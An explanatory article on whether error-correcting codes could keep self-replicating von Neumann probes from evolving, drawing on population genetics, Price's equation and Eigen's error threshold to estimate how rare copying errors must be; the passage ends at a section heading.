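# Can error correction stop self-replicating space probes from evolving?

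## What a self-replicating probe copies and what evolution needs

A self-replicating space probe, or von Neumann probe, is a hypothetical spacecraft that would fly to another star, mine an asteroid or small moon there, build copies of itself from the material and send them on to other stars. The machinery it would need is well beyond present engineering. The idea appeals largely because whoever pays for the first probe gets the rest almost free. Since each probe makes several more, the probes could multiply until they had reached every star in the galaxy.

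The same growth is a reason for worry. Living things copy themselves with occasional mistakes, and natural selection acting on those mistakes has produced new species. Probes that made copies of copies for long enough might also evolve, and the descendants that came to dominate might be the ones that replicate fastest or ignore a limit their makers had imposed. Error correction might prevent this. Engineers can store data with enough redundancy that a machine can find and correct wrong bits, and a probe could do this to its construction plans before every copy. People who have thought about replicating machines disagree on whether that would be enough. With no probes to observe, they base their arguments on coding theory, cryptography, population genetics and experiments on living populations.

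### How mutation entered the debate on absent probes

In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann outlined how a machine could build another like itself. In 1960 the astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that advanced civilisations might send intelligent probes to the stars to look for life. His proposal did not require the probes to replicate, as an article on the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams (2013) points out. Others later combined the two ideas.

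Self-replicating probes became part of an argument about aliens in the 1970s. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's calculation that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cover the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Since no aliens have arrived, Hart concluded that no other civilisation in the galaxy is capable of space flight. Frank Tipler then replaced the colonists with self-replicating probes and argued that nothing could stop their spread once it had started.

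Tipler's version depends on probes working as well after many generations as the first one did. In *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, the biologist Axel Kowald (2015) argued that they would not, because machines of finite accuracy build slightly worse machines, which build worse ones still, until every civilisation's probes break down within a small sphere around their home. Universe Today's *Maybe Self-Replicating Robot Probes are Destroying Each Other* reports Duncan Forgan's proposal that self-replicating probes destroy one another. Inherited changes would explain an empty solar system if they made probes worse with every copy, but would make it harder to explain if probes evolved to replicate faster.

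People have considered how to keep replicators from evolving mainly in another field, molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace the fear of self-replicating machines getting out of control back to writers of the 1910s. They also helped draft guidelines that the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, completed in 2000. The guidelines discourage evolution in any self-replicating manufacturing system and recommend that replicated information be error-free.

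### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's design for a self-replicating machine uses the machine's description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a string of symbols to copy without interpreting them. Because the machine copies the description directly, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin's history of the early work on such machines, describes the three units the design requires: a constructor that reads a description and builds whatever it specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that switches the other two on and off.

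Replication then takes three steps. First, the controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description. The controller then passes one copy to the constructor, which follows it to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches another copy of the description to the new machine and releases it. None of the three units can reproduce itself alone. The description can also include parts unrelated to replication, which the constructor will build as well.

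In a probe, the constructor is the mining and manufacturing plant, the copier and controller are computers, and the additional parts might include a telescope and a radio. The description is the *blueprint*, a digital file. A *copying event* is the construction of one new probe, including its blueprint. A *generation* is the step from parent to daughter, and a *lineage* is a probe and all its descendants.

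The separation between blueprint and builder is important. In 1944, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described chromosomes as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner, quoted in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, faulted Schrödinger for missing the separation and credited von Neumann with seeing it.

Suppose that a speck of dust chips the mirror of a probe's telescope. That probe has a poor telescope from then on, but its daughters get sound mirrors, because the constructor works from the blueprint and takes no measurements from the parent. Now suppose that radiation flips a bit in the blueprint, and that this bit helps to fix the curvature of the mirror. The parent's telescope is as good as before. Every daughter gets a bad one, along with the altered blueprint from which it will build daughters of its own. The altered bit is a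 *heritable fault*, a deviation from the original design that a probe passes on; the chipped mirror is not. (There is an awkward exception, a misbuilt tool that misbuilds its own replacement in the same way, so that the flaw persists with the blueprint intact.)

Von Neumann worked out what random changes would do to his machine. A change in the body of the constructor, copier or controller usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. A change in the part of the description that specifies those units produces a sterile daughter. But a change in the part that specifies an additional component produces a daughter that replicates as well as its parent and passes the change on to its descendants. He concluded that a random mutation would most probably be lethal but need not be.

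A probe could therefore still copy itself after losing a part that limits replication, such as a counter that stops it from building copies after a set number, unless its designers make the rest of the probe depend on that part.

Von Neumann wanted a definition of self-reproduction that would exclude growing crystals, so he required "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well as the ability to make a like machine. Taylor and Dorin stress that he also hoped evolution would produce automata complex enough to solve hard practical problems. In *Study of inheritable mutations in von Neumann self-reproducing automata*, Yinusa and Nehaniv tested his idea in simulation by altering the description at several points at once and following the effects through later generations. The designers of a probe would want to prevent inherited change, and his scheme doesn't rule that out, because it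 permits such change without guaranteeing it.

### What natural selection requires

A system can copy itself without evolving. *Cellular automata* are grids of cells that change state according to fixed rules. In 1984, Christopher Langton published a pattern of cells, a loop, that makes copies of itself. According to the review *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), the first loops to evolve by spontaneous variation and natural selection appeared in 1999. The review therefore uses "self-replication" for making identical copies and "self-reproduction" for copying in which variation can occur and pass to offspring.

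The biologist John Maynard Smith, whose criteria Freitas and Merkle adopt, held that evolution requires multiplication, heredity (like produces like) and variability, meaning that heredity is sometimes inexact. A population with these properties evolves if some of the inherited differences affect survival or the number of offspring.

Price's equation, which the American scientist George Price published in the 1970s, turns these conditions into a quantity. Let *z* be any measurable characteristic and *w* relative fitness, the number of offspring that an individual leaves divided by the average number. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it, the change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next is

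change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The first term, the covariance of fitness with the characteristic, measures selection. The second term measures transmission. In it, Δ*z* is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents. If offspring match their parents exactly, the second term is zero and the equation reduces to the simple form, where the change equals the covariance.

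As an example, a population of 100 probes might contain 90 that follow the original design and 10 *runaway variants*, probes with a heritable fault that makes them replicate faster or ignore a restraint. If *z* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, the average of *z* is the variants' share, 0.10. If each original leaves two daughters and each variant leaves three, the next generation, counting only daughters, has 180 originals and 30 variants. The variants' share rises to 30/210, or about 0.143. The equation gives the same increase. The average number of daughters is 2.1, so a variant's relative fitness, *w*, is 3/2.1, or about 1.43. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages, which is 0.10 × 1.43 − 1 × 0.10, or about 0.043.

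With two types, the covariance also equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in relative fitness, where *p* is the variants' share. If *p* is zero, the covariance is zero, however large an advantage a variant would have had. If *p* is one in a million, the variants' share rises by only about half a millionth in the first generation, but the ratio of variants to originals grows by half every generation, and the variants are in the majority after 35. This requires both types to keep reproducing at these rates for 35 generations, which is a large assumption because the fleet is running out of stars.

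Repair acts through the transmission term. Suppose that checking against an intact copy of the blueprint restores the original design in a third of the variants' daughters. Then 20 of the 30 daughters remain variants, and the variants' share falls to 20/210, or 0.095. Selection added 4.3 percentage points to that share, and repair removed 4.8. An imperfect repair system can therefore keep a variant from spreading, provided that it outweighs the variant's advantage and has a correct copy to compare with.

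Gardner insists that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself; someone has to supply the fitnesses and the error rates. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used it to argue that people see evolution in too many places. Corporations compete, die and now and then spin off new ones, but a corporation's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, and so selection cannot accumulate. A gene with a 3 per cent advantage, by contrast, needs 768 generations to spread on his figures, and DNA is accurate enough to last that long. He lists what strong cumulative selection takes:

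- entities that replicate
- substantial variation in their characteristics
- substantial variation in their reproduction
- a persistent correlation between the two
- accurate inheritance of characteristics over many generations
- frequent births, amounting to a significant part of the breeding population
- all of this continuing through many iterations

A digital blueprint meets the inheritance condition extremely well. This somewhat complicates the case for error correction, because accurate copying makes new variants rare but also preserves any variant whose altered blueprint the probe accepts as correct. Yudkowsky's hopes rest on the other conditions not being met, mainly because there is too little variation, and on replicators exhausting their resources within a few generations.

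However, as a reader objected in a comment under the essay, his list describes what it takes to evolve complex adaptations, and a runaway probe doesn't have to be one. For example, tiny replicating robots might be designed to multiply until a separate circuit switches replication off. If a single mutation left one robot's offspring without a working circuit, its descendants would multiply without limit after one step of selection. Mutation is much more likely to break a restraint than to build a new organ, so probes could be dangerous without meeting every condition on the list.

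### The argument that any variation suffices

The case for expecting runaway probes runs as follows.

1. Over the whole history of the fleet, some heritable fault occurs.
2. Some of the probes with such faults can still replicate.
3. Some of these replicate faster than the original design or escape a restraint.
4. These runaway variants spread, and nothing suppresses them.
5. There is enough time for them to do so.

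All five have to hold. The first three become more plausible as the number of copying events grows, because even a minute chance per copy can then produce a few cases. The fourth does not follow from the first three, because a new variant begins as a single probe, which may suffer an accident before it replicates. Yudkowsky notes that even in ordinary population genetics, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population.

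Perry Metzger, whom Yudkowsky quotes, compares getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Yudkowsky replies that designers can deprive selection of the variation it needs by encrypting the replication instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles them all. Freitas and Merkle also hold that designers can and should remove the capacity to evolve, for instance by halting construction if a checksum, a short value computed from the instructions, shows that they have changed. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, a paper on a self-replicating machine for the Moon, Ellery and Eiben (2019) call evolutionary divergence inevitable and suggest that one way to read the effect of error-correcting codes is that "we have slowed evolution rather than halted it". Kowald expects lineages to collapse because of construction errors, even when no bit of the blueprint has changed.

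Metzger's claim is too strong as a general law. The conditions he names are limited resources and competing actors that pass on their characteristics. A fleet of identical probes would meet both conditions, but the covariance would stay at zero. The open question is how close to identical the probes would stay.

A separate claim, which does not depend on premise 1, is that probes may come to differ even if every copy is perfect. Darwin's statement of natural selection, quoted in *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness*, covers variation "from whatever cause proceeding". Probes that learn could acquire different habits at different stars and pass them on to their offspring. Freitas and Merkle warn that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more varied sources and pass richer memories to their offspring, and Ellery and Eiben would not let their machines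 learn at all. Probes may even differ at launch. The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's list also described a type of coloniser that starts out very rare but comes to dominate the frontier because it spreads faster. Error correction would preserve that type as faithfully as the others.

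## How many copies settling a galaxy takes and how rare errors must be

Whether a runaway variant ever arises depends largely on how many times probes copy themselves, while the time selection has to act on it depends on the number of generations. These two numbers are often confused in arguments about evolving probes, although there can be millions of times more copies than generations.

### Copying events and generations

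Every probe except the first comes from exactly one copying event. Putting a probe at each of 100 billion (10^11) stars therefore takes about 10^11 copying events, regardless of the routes the probes fly or how many copies each one builds. The number of generations, however, can range from one, if the first probe builds all the others, to about 10^11, if each probe builds only one copy.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated a fleet in which each probe releases one replica when it reaches a star, and parent and daughter then fly on to different stars. If nothing interrupted the doubling, such a fleet would pass 10^11 probes after 37 doublings, since 2^37 is about 1.37 × 10^11.

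The fleet would run out of stars within reach well before the 37th doubling, however. With stars 5 light years apart, a probe can be at most 185 light years from home after 37 steps. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, puts about 15,000 stars within 100 light years of Earth, which at the same density makes about 95,000 within 185. Once the fleet ran out of stars within reach, distance would set the number of generations. The galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light years across, so probes that move 5 light years at a time need 20,000 steps to cross it.

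These figures make up a *reference case*, a worked example against which to test claims about error rates:

- a blueprint of 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes
- 10^11 copying events, one for each star
- stars 5 light years apart
- 500 years of travel per step, at 1 per cent of the speed of light, and 500 years of building

At 1,000 years a step, the probes cross the disc in 20 million years.

Published models mostly agree with these inputs. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for filling the galaxy, and takes the number of replications to be roughly the number of stars, about 10^11. Barlow counts 4 × 10^11 stars. The building time matches that of a probe Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which needed 500 years to replicate, largely because it gathered fuel slowly. For star spacing,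 Barlow's count of nearby stars gives one star per cube 6.5 light years on a side, and Nicholson and Forgan's simulated stars are packed about twice as closely.

Barlow's probes need only about 1,000 generations, compared with 20,000 in the reference case, because they fly up to 100 light years at a time.

The size of the blueprint is the least certain input. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate that recording the connections in a human brain would take 100 terabytes, which is 800 times the size of the reference blueprint. A probe that carried a mind of that size would need an error rate per bit 800 times lower to run the same overall risk. Barlow thinks a probe's decisions would require great skill within narrow limits, but not human-level initiative.

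Nicholson and Forgan assume that "no mistakes in the building or programming of new probes are ever made", so their simulation is evidence about timing but not about mutation.

### Where millions of generations would come from

Settling the galaxy once does not take millions of generations, even in short hops. Probes would reach that number only if they kept replacing one another after every star had one. If each probe built a successor after 1,000 years, and this continued for a billion years, there would be a million further generations. With 10^11 probes in service, that would mean 10^17 copying events.

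Some probes would probably need replacing, because machines wear out. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which settlements have finite lifetimes and the stars drift, leaving clusters of settled worlds with unvisited regions between them. Filling those gaps would take more copies. A probe that repaired itself part by part would need fewer successors, but it could introduce an error each time it rewrote its stored blueprint.

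### The expected number of runaway variants

The average number of runaway variants that a programme would produce, if it could be run many times over, is

expected runaway variants = *N* × *u* × *f*

Here *N* is the number of copying events, *u* is the chance that a copying event introduces a heritable fault, and *f* is the fraction of those faults that produce a runaway variant still able to replicate. If faults come only from wrong bits, and wrong bits are rare, *u* is the number of bits in the blueprint multiplied by the chance of an uncorrected error in each.

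The reference case involves copying 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^23 bits. At an error rate of 10^-23 per bit, the expected number of faulty bits in the entire fleet is one, counting each fault only when it first arises, and the chance of having none is 37 per cent. An error rate of 10^-29 would reduce the expected number to one millionth.

Most faults would not produce a runaway variant, so the error rate could be higher than this. Suppose a million of the blueprint's 10^12 bits specify a mechanism that stops replication, and changing any one of them disables it without harming the rest of the probe. Then *f*, the fraction of errors that produce a runaway variant, is one in a million, and the expected number of such variants reaches one at an error rate of 10^-17. Nobody knows the real value of *f*, which depends on the design. Von Neumann expected most mutations to be lethal but gave no number.

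A rate like 10^-23 would also be hard to confirm by experiment. A test rig that copied 10^12 bits a second would take about 3,200 years to copy 10^23 bits. Engineers would probably have to calculate the rate from the behaviour of the components, usually by assuming that errors occur independently. That assumption would fail if a flaw in the copying software caused the same error in every probe, or if a burst of radiation damaged several stored copies at once.

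Wiley argues that 10^11 replications is a small number by biological standards. He is answering the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, who held that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might turn them into a kind of technological cancer. A human body goes through about 10^16 cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the fleet's total, and many people never develop cancer. Wiley concludes that, even without good engineering, the fleet's risk of cancer should be about 1/100,000 of one person's.

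Nicholson and Forgan call this comparison incorrect because a probe would have many parts comparable to cells, as well as complex software. Counting bits copied instead of cell divisions answers part of their objection. A human cell's DNA holds about 10^10 bits, so a body copies about 10^26 bits in a lifetime. That is a thousand times as many as in the reference case, a much smaller margin than Wiley's. With a billion years of replacement, the fleet would copy 10^29 bits, a thousand times as many as the body. The comparison also assumes that a probe is as hard to turn cancerous as a cell, which usually needs several mutations first.

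### Whether a single variant survives

The chance that a lone variant escapes early accidents depends on the size of its advantage. Let 1 + *s* be the average number of daughters per probe in the variant's lineage, in a population where the original design averages one and so only replaces itself. Let *p* be the chance that the lineage never dies out. It dies out only if the lineages of all the daughters do. If the number of daughters varies at random around its average (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events), then

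1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*)

When *s* is small, the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*, which is where Yudkowsky's 6 per cent chance for a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage comes from. Multiplying the expected number of variants by *p* gives the expected number that become established. With a 3 per cent advantage, about 17 variants would have to arise, on average, for one to become established.

The 2*s* approximation fails for large advantages. It gives a variant that averages 1.5 daughters a 100 per cent chance of lasting, but the true chance is 58 per cent. The approximation also fails while a fleet is doubling freely. If each probe averages two surviving daughters, even a variant with no advantage has an 80 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage. A fault in the first few dozen generations is therefore far more likely to persist than the same fault later. Once the settled region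 is large, each probe at its edge has on average only about one empty star to fill, so chance again eliminates most slightly faster variants. A probe's position at the edge then also affects whether its lineage lasts.

### Does any nonzero error rate suffice?

One common argument is that perfect copying is impossible, so probes will eventually evolve however good their error correction. The chance of at least one runaway variant is 1 − e^(−*E*), where *E* is the expected number of such variants. If the error rate is fixed above zero and some errors would produce a runaway variant, *E* grows in proportion to the number of copies, so unlimited copying makes a runaway variant practically certain.

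If a programme stops after a finite number of copies and its designers make *E* one in a million, the chance of any runaway variant is also about one in a million, even though the error rate is not zero. Extending the programme from one settlement of the galaxy to a billion years of replacement multiplies *E* by a million, which the designers could offset by making errors a million times rarer. Error-correcting codes can make errors that much rarer with a modest amount of extra data, if the errors are of a kind the codes can handle.

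So the claim that any nonzero error rate suffices is true only of fleets that never stop copying. The designers of a finite fleet have to decide how long it will run and what risk they will accept, and then meet the corresponding error rate. This is difficult because a fault can change the fleet's size and lifetime.

### The resource limit and the broken shut-off

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that selection can continue past his resource limit only if a large part of the population repeatedly dies and makes room for new individuals. He imagines tiny machines that copy themselves every 1,000 seconds. Armstrong and Sandberg quote a mass of about 4 × 10^-18 kg for one of the smallest proposed self-replicating machines. Starting from a single machine of that mass, converting the entire Earth would take about 140 doublings, or less than two days at Yudkowsky's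 rate. He suggests the machines would be so durable that less than one generation might pass between then and the Sun's death.

Selection has little effect when there are few generations. A 3 per cent advantage multiplies the ratio of variants to originals by about 63 over 140 generations, but only by about three over 37. A variant that began as one machine among billions would still be rare when the material ran out.

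Yudkowsky was writing about machines that consume a planet, and his argument is weaker for probes that cross a galaxy in short hops. In the reference case, crossing the disc from edge to edge takes 20,000 generations, far more than the 768 he allows for a gene with a 3 per cent advantage to spread. His argument fits Barlow's 1,000 generations a little better, and it fits best when each probe flies a long way and builds many daughters.

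The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the reader who objected that a single mutation could disable a shut-off circuit. His objection does not depend on the number of generations, and breaking a restraint is much easier than building something new. With 10^11 copies and an error rate of 10^-17 per bit, the expected number of probes with a broken shut-off is one, if changing any one of a million bits will break it. If an improvement needs two particular bits to change in the same copying event, the expected number of probes with that improvement is 10^11 × (10^-17)^2, or 10^-23. Selection could assemble such an improvement in stages if the first change were useful by itself.

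A variant of this kind would also escape the resource limit that stops the original probes. Barlow's probes weigh about 10^10 kg with fuel, and he calculates that building a factory and 10,000 of them would use at most a handful of minor planets and comets. A probe that ignored its quota could use the rest of the system. The solar system's asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kg, enough by mass alone for 240 billion such probes, although not all of it would be suitable material. A runaway variant could therefore make more copies in one planetary system than the designers had planned for the galaxy. Their value of *N* limits the chance of the first escape, but it does not limit what the escaped lineage may become.

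### Launching directly to most targets

Armstrong and Sandberg propose replacing the short hops with direct flights. In their plan, a civilisation dismantles Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which powers fixed launchers such as electromagnetic guns. They focus mainly on reaching other galaxies, but they apply the method to ours too. Probes leave for stars throughout the galaxy at almost the same time, and "two or three generations of replicators" reach nearly every star.

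Direct launch hardly changes the number of copies, since each of the 2.5 × 10^11 stars still needs a probe. It mainly reduces the number of copies that have descendants. For example, a home system could launch 500,000 probes, and each could build 500,000 more at its destination, making 2.5 × 10^11 in two generations. Only the first 500,000 would be meant to build daughters. A slightly faster variant would have almost no time to benefit from its advantage, and the home system could check every blueprint it launched against the original.

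The other 2.5 × 10^11 probes would still be dangerous if they carried the machinery to replicate and only an instruction stopped them, because a fault in that instruction would start a new lineage, as in the reference case. Barlow proposes leaving the machinery out. After the first million or so systems, each colony that sends probes onward would build about 10 full probes and send simpler ones, which cannot replicate, to all the other stars in its area. This reduces the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000. He also suggests software limits on the number of generations, but these limits are part of the blueprint and can develop faults like any other part.

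The table compares these programmes, assuming each uses a blueprint of 10^12 bits. The last column gives the error rate at which the expected number of faulty bits, harmful or not, is one.

| Programme | Copying events | Generations in the longest line | Errors per bit copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Sandberg, direct launch | 2.5 × 10^11 | 2–3 | 4 × 10^-24 |
| Barlow, all probes able to replicate | 4 × 10^11 | about 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^-24 |
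| Barlow, mostly probes that cannot replicate | about 4 × 10^8 | about 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^-21 |
| Reference case | 10^11 | about 20,000 | 10^-23 |
| Reference case with replacement for a billion years | 10^17 | about 1 million | 10^-29 |

Errors still build up in a probe's stored blueprint on a direct flight. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, one flight across the disc takes 10 million years, the same total time that probes in the reference case spend in flight over 20,000 hops. The blueprint is therefore exposed to radiation for just as long, and the probe has to repair it on the journey, though a higher launch speed shortens the exposure.

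A civilisation could also do without replication. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) estimates that 4 ordinary probes would take about 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy, but that a fleet of 256 probes, each carrying 256 smaller ones, would cut exploration times to 40 to 60 million years. That is slower than the reference case but within the range that Wiley cites for self-replicating probes. The civilisation would have to build all 65,000 or so craft itself, but none of them could pass a fault on to a daughter probe.

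## The error rate at which a lineage loses its design

The calculations so far assume that faults are rare and nearly every probe carries an intact blueprint. If copying were much less accurate, faulty copies would appear faster than selection could remove them, until no probe carried the original design. In *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, the chemist Manfred Eigen (1971) calculated when this happens to self-copying molecules, as part of a theory of the origin of life. He found that it depends mainly on the length of the molecule and the accuracy of copying. The *error threshold* is the copying error rate above which selection can no longer maintain a design.

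A probe's designers would have to keep the error rate below this threshold for the fleet to survive. But staying below it makes evolution possible rather than stopping it.

### Deriving the threshold

The model has one *master sequence*, the best replicator in the population, which is *L* symbols long. For a probe, the master is the original blueprint and the symbols are bits. If each bit has a probability *q* of being copied correctly, independently of the others, a complete copy is correct with probability *q*^*L*. With 100 bits and 99 per cent accuracy per bit, only about 37 per cent of copies are free of errors.

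Now suppose that the master replicates *σ* times as fast as its mutants, and that mutants never mutate back. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, write this as two rate equations, one for the master and one for all the mutants together. Let *x* be the master's share of the population. That share stops changing when the master's output of correct copies matches the average output of the whole population:

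*σq*^*L* = *σx* + (1 − *x*), so *x* = (*σq*^*L* − 1)/(*σ* − 1)

The share is above zero only if *σq*^*L* is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest sequence that selection can maintain:

*L* < ln *σ* / (−ln *q*) ≈ ln *σ* / (1 − *q*)

The approximation holds when errors are rare. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) uses the same condition to estimate that molecules copying themselves without proofreading could be only 100 to 1,000 symbols long. Such molecules would have been too short to encode the machinery for copying more accurately, a problem biologists call Eigen's paradox. Probes would avoid it because their builders could supply accurate copying from the start.

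For the reference blueprint of 10^12 bits, with *σ* = 2, the threshold is 0.69/10^12, or about 7 × 10^-13 errors per bit. At that rate, each new blueprint has an average of 0.7 wrong bits. At an error rate of 10^-13, 81 per cent of probes would carry the intact design once the population had stabilised. At 5 × 10^-13, 21 per cent would. At 10^-12, just above the threshold, only two or three probes in a million would carry it after 37 generations, and the share would keep falling.

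A much better design can tolerate only a slightly higher error rate, because that rate depends on the logarithm of *σ*. An original that replicates 1,000 times as fast as its mutants can tolerate only ten times as many errors as one that replicates twice as fast.

### The cloud of mutants

Just below the threshold, most of the population are mutants. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster later named such a population a *quasispecies*. It consists of a master sequence and a cloud of mutants, which copying errors keep replenishing as selection removes them. Because copying errors can also turn one mutant into another or back into the master, the master's success depends partly on how well its mutants replicate. Selection therefore acts on the master and its mutants as a group.

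*Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* describes experiments that fit this picture. In them, a complex population of vesicular stomatitis virus kept highly fit variants at low levels. But in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, Wilke (2005) wrote that no experiment had yet demonstrated such effects unequivocally, and showed that the theory is mathematically the same as the older idea of a balance between mutation and selection.

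A population can sustain a cloud of mutants only if the number of individuals multiplied by the mutation rate per genome is well above one (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005, *Quasispecies Made Simple*). When the product is far below one, each mutation usually spreads through the population or disappears before the next arises, so the population consists of a single type with perhaps a few recent mutants. If 10^11 probes all competed with one another, the product would equal one at 10^-11 faults per copy, or 10^-23 per bit. At that rate, the expected number of faulty bits in the reference fleet's whole history is also one.

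### Three ranges of error rate

The two limits divide the possible error rates for the reference fleet into three ranges.

| Errors per bit copied | Average wrong bits per new blueprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7 × 10^-13 | More than 0.7 | The original design disappears |
| Between 10^-23 and 7 × 10^-13 | 10^-11 to 0.7 | The original design persists and produces variants |
| Below 10^-23 | Less than 10^-11 | A variant is unlikely to appear at all |

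The middle range, in which evolution can occur, is wide: its upper limit is about 70 billion times its lower limit. The upper limit is ln *σ*/*L* and the lower limit is 1/(*NL*), where *L* is the length of the blueprint and *N* is the number of copying events. Their ratio is *N* ln *σ*, which doesn't depend on *L*. A shorter blueprint would therefore make both limits easier to meet, but only a programme with fewer copying events would narrow the range. Even the looser limit of 10^-17, for a fleet in which one fault in a million produces a runaway variant, is 70,000 times lower than the upper limit.

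Suppose engineers improve a fleet's error rate from 10^-12, at which the design would decay within a few dozen generations, to 10^-15. About 99.8 per cent of probes would then be intact, but 10^11 copying events would still produce about 100 million faulty blueprints. Any of these that specified a faster probe would pass on its advantage with the same accuracy, so the improvement that saved the lineage would also make it capable of evolving.

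Eigen wanted evolution to happen, so he regarded a moderate error rate as useful. He wrote that copying should be accurate enough for the master to survive, but otherwise as inaccurate as possible, to supply mutants from which progress could come. With perfect copying, the system "could not evolve further". He also described the balance between master and mutants as metastable, meaning that it lasts only until a mutant with an advantage appears and becomes the new master. A runaway variant would be such a mutant, but the threshold calculation excludes it by assuming that every mutant is worse than the master.

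### A landscape with more than one peak

Biologists picture the replication rates of all possible sequences as a landscape in which height represents fitness. In the simple model, the landscape is a flat plain with a single peak, because all mutants replicate at the same lower rate than the master, the sequence at the peak. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026) gives the master a fitness of 10 and all other sequences a fitness of 1, and calculates the balance between mutation and selection for lengths from 5 to 100 symbols. The error threshold becomes sharper as the sequence gets longer.

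Many bits in a real blueprint could probably change without affecting replication. If 99 per cent were like this, only 10^10 bits would count towards *L*, and the threshold would rise to 7 × 10^-11. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) adds that a fitness landscape with many peaks and valleys may turn the sharp threshold into a gradual decline. Information can also survive higher error rates if many sequences work equally well and single mutations connect them.

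Population size also matters, because Eigen's equations describe an infinite population. Wilke reports that the threshold depends only weakly on population size. *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model* (2025) derives a more general formula, in which the threshold can differ considerably from Eigen's if the population is too small relative to the number of possible states. A blueprint of 10^12 bits has 2^(10^12) possible versions, far more than any fleet could sample. The figure of 7 × 10^-13 is therefore only a rough estimate for probes. Even if it were wrong by a factor of 1,000, the middle range would still span at least seven orders of magnitude.

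The model also assumes that a type's replication rate doesn't depend on how common other types are. Wilke notes that the model's conclusions fail when this assumption is false. They would not apply, for example, to a variant that took other probes apart for materials, because it would replicate fastest when other probes were plentiful.

### Survival of the flattest

Near the threshold, a slower replicator can beat a faster one if mutations do it less harm. Bull and colleagues illustrate this with two types, which have fitnesses of 3 and 2. If mutation ruins half of the first type's offspring and a quarter of the second's, each type leaves 1.5 sound offspring and they are evenly matched. If the mutation rate rises any further, the slower type wins.

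Wilke, Wang, Ofria and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, tested this with self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete for processor time. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations that differed only in mutation rate, with one rate four times the other. In 12 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the lower rate replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the higher rate. The researchers then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster program had the advantage at low rates but lost it to the slower one as the rate rose. The slower programs occupied lower but flatter parts of the fitness landscape, where a typical mutation did less damage.

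Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated the 12 competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005). In the original experiments, which used 3,600 programs, the switch came at 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome, with an average of about 1.4. When they varied the starting conditions at random, the average rose to about 2.0. One pair switched at 0.5 instead of about 3.5, and another showed no clear pattern. They reproduced the effect, but the mutation rate at which it appeared depended partly on chance.

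For the reference blueprint, one or two mutations per copy would mean an error rate of 1 to 2 × 10^-12 per bit, which is above the threshold for *σ* = 2. At 10^-17 errors per bit, only one copy in 100,000 would contain a fault, so complete immunity to faults would raise a probe's output of sound daughters by only a thousandth of a per cent. A variant that replicated 1 per cent faster would have a far larger advantage, so survival of the flattest matters only to fleets with very poor copying.

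Designers might still build in tolerance for other reasons. *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* reports that simulated organisms withstand mutations better when their genes interact less and each gene affects fewer traits. A probe with similarly independent parts would be more likely to keep replicating after a fault. This would help the fleet survive, but it would also let more faulty probes start their own lineages.

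Tejero and colleagues argue that losing the design at the error threshold is a case of survival of the flattest, in which mutants displace the master design because further mutations harm them less. *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* describes evolution as effectively stopping beyond the threshold, but that result depends on a fitness landscape in which all the mutants are equally fit, so selection cannot favour any of them. When Tejero and colleagues made some mutants more tolerant of mutations than others, the population moved towards the tolerant ones, even above the threshold. A fleet that had lost its original design might therefore continue to evolve, provided that some of the faulty designs could still replicate.

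### When most faults are lethal

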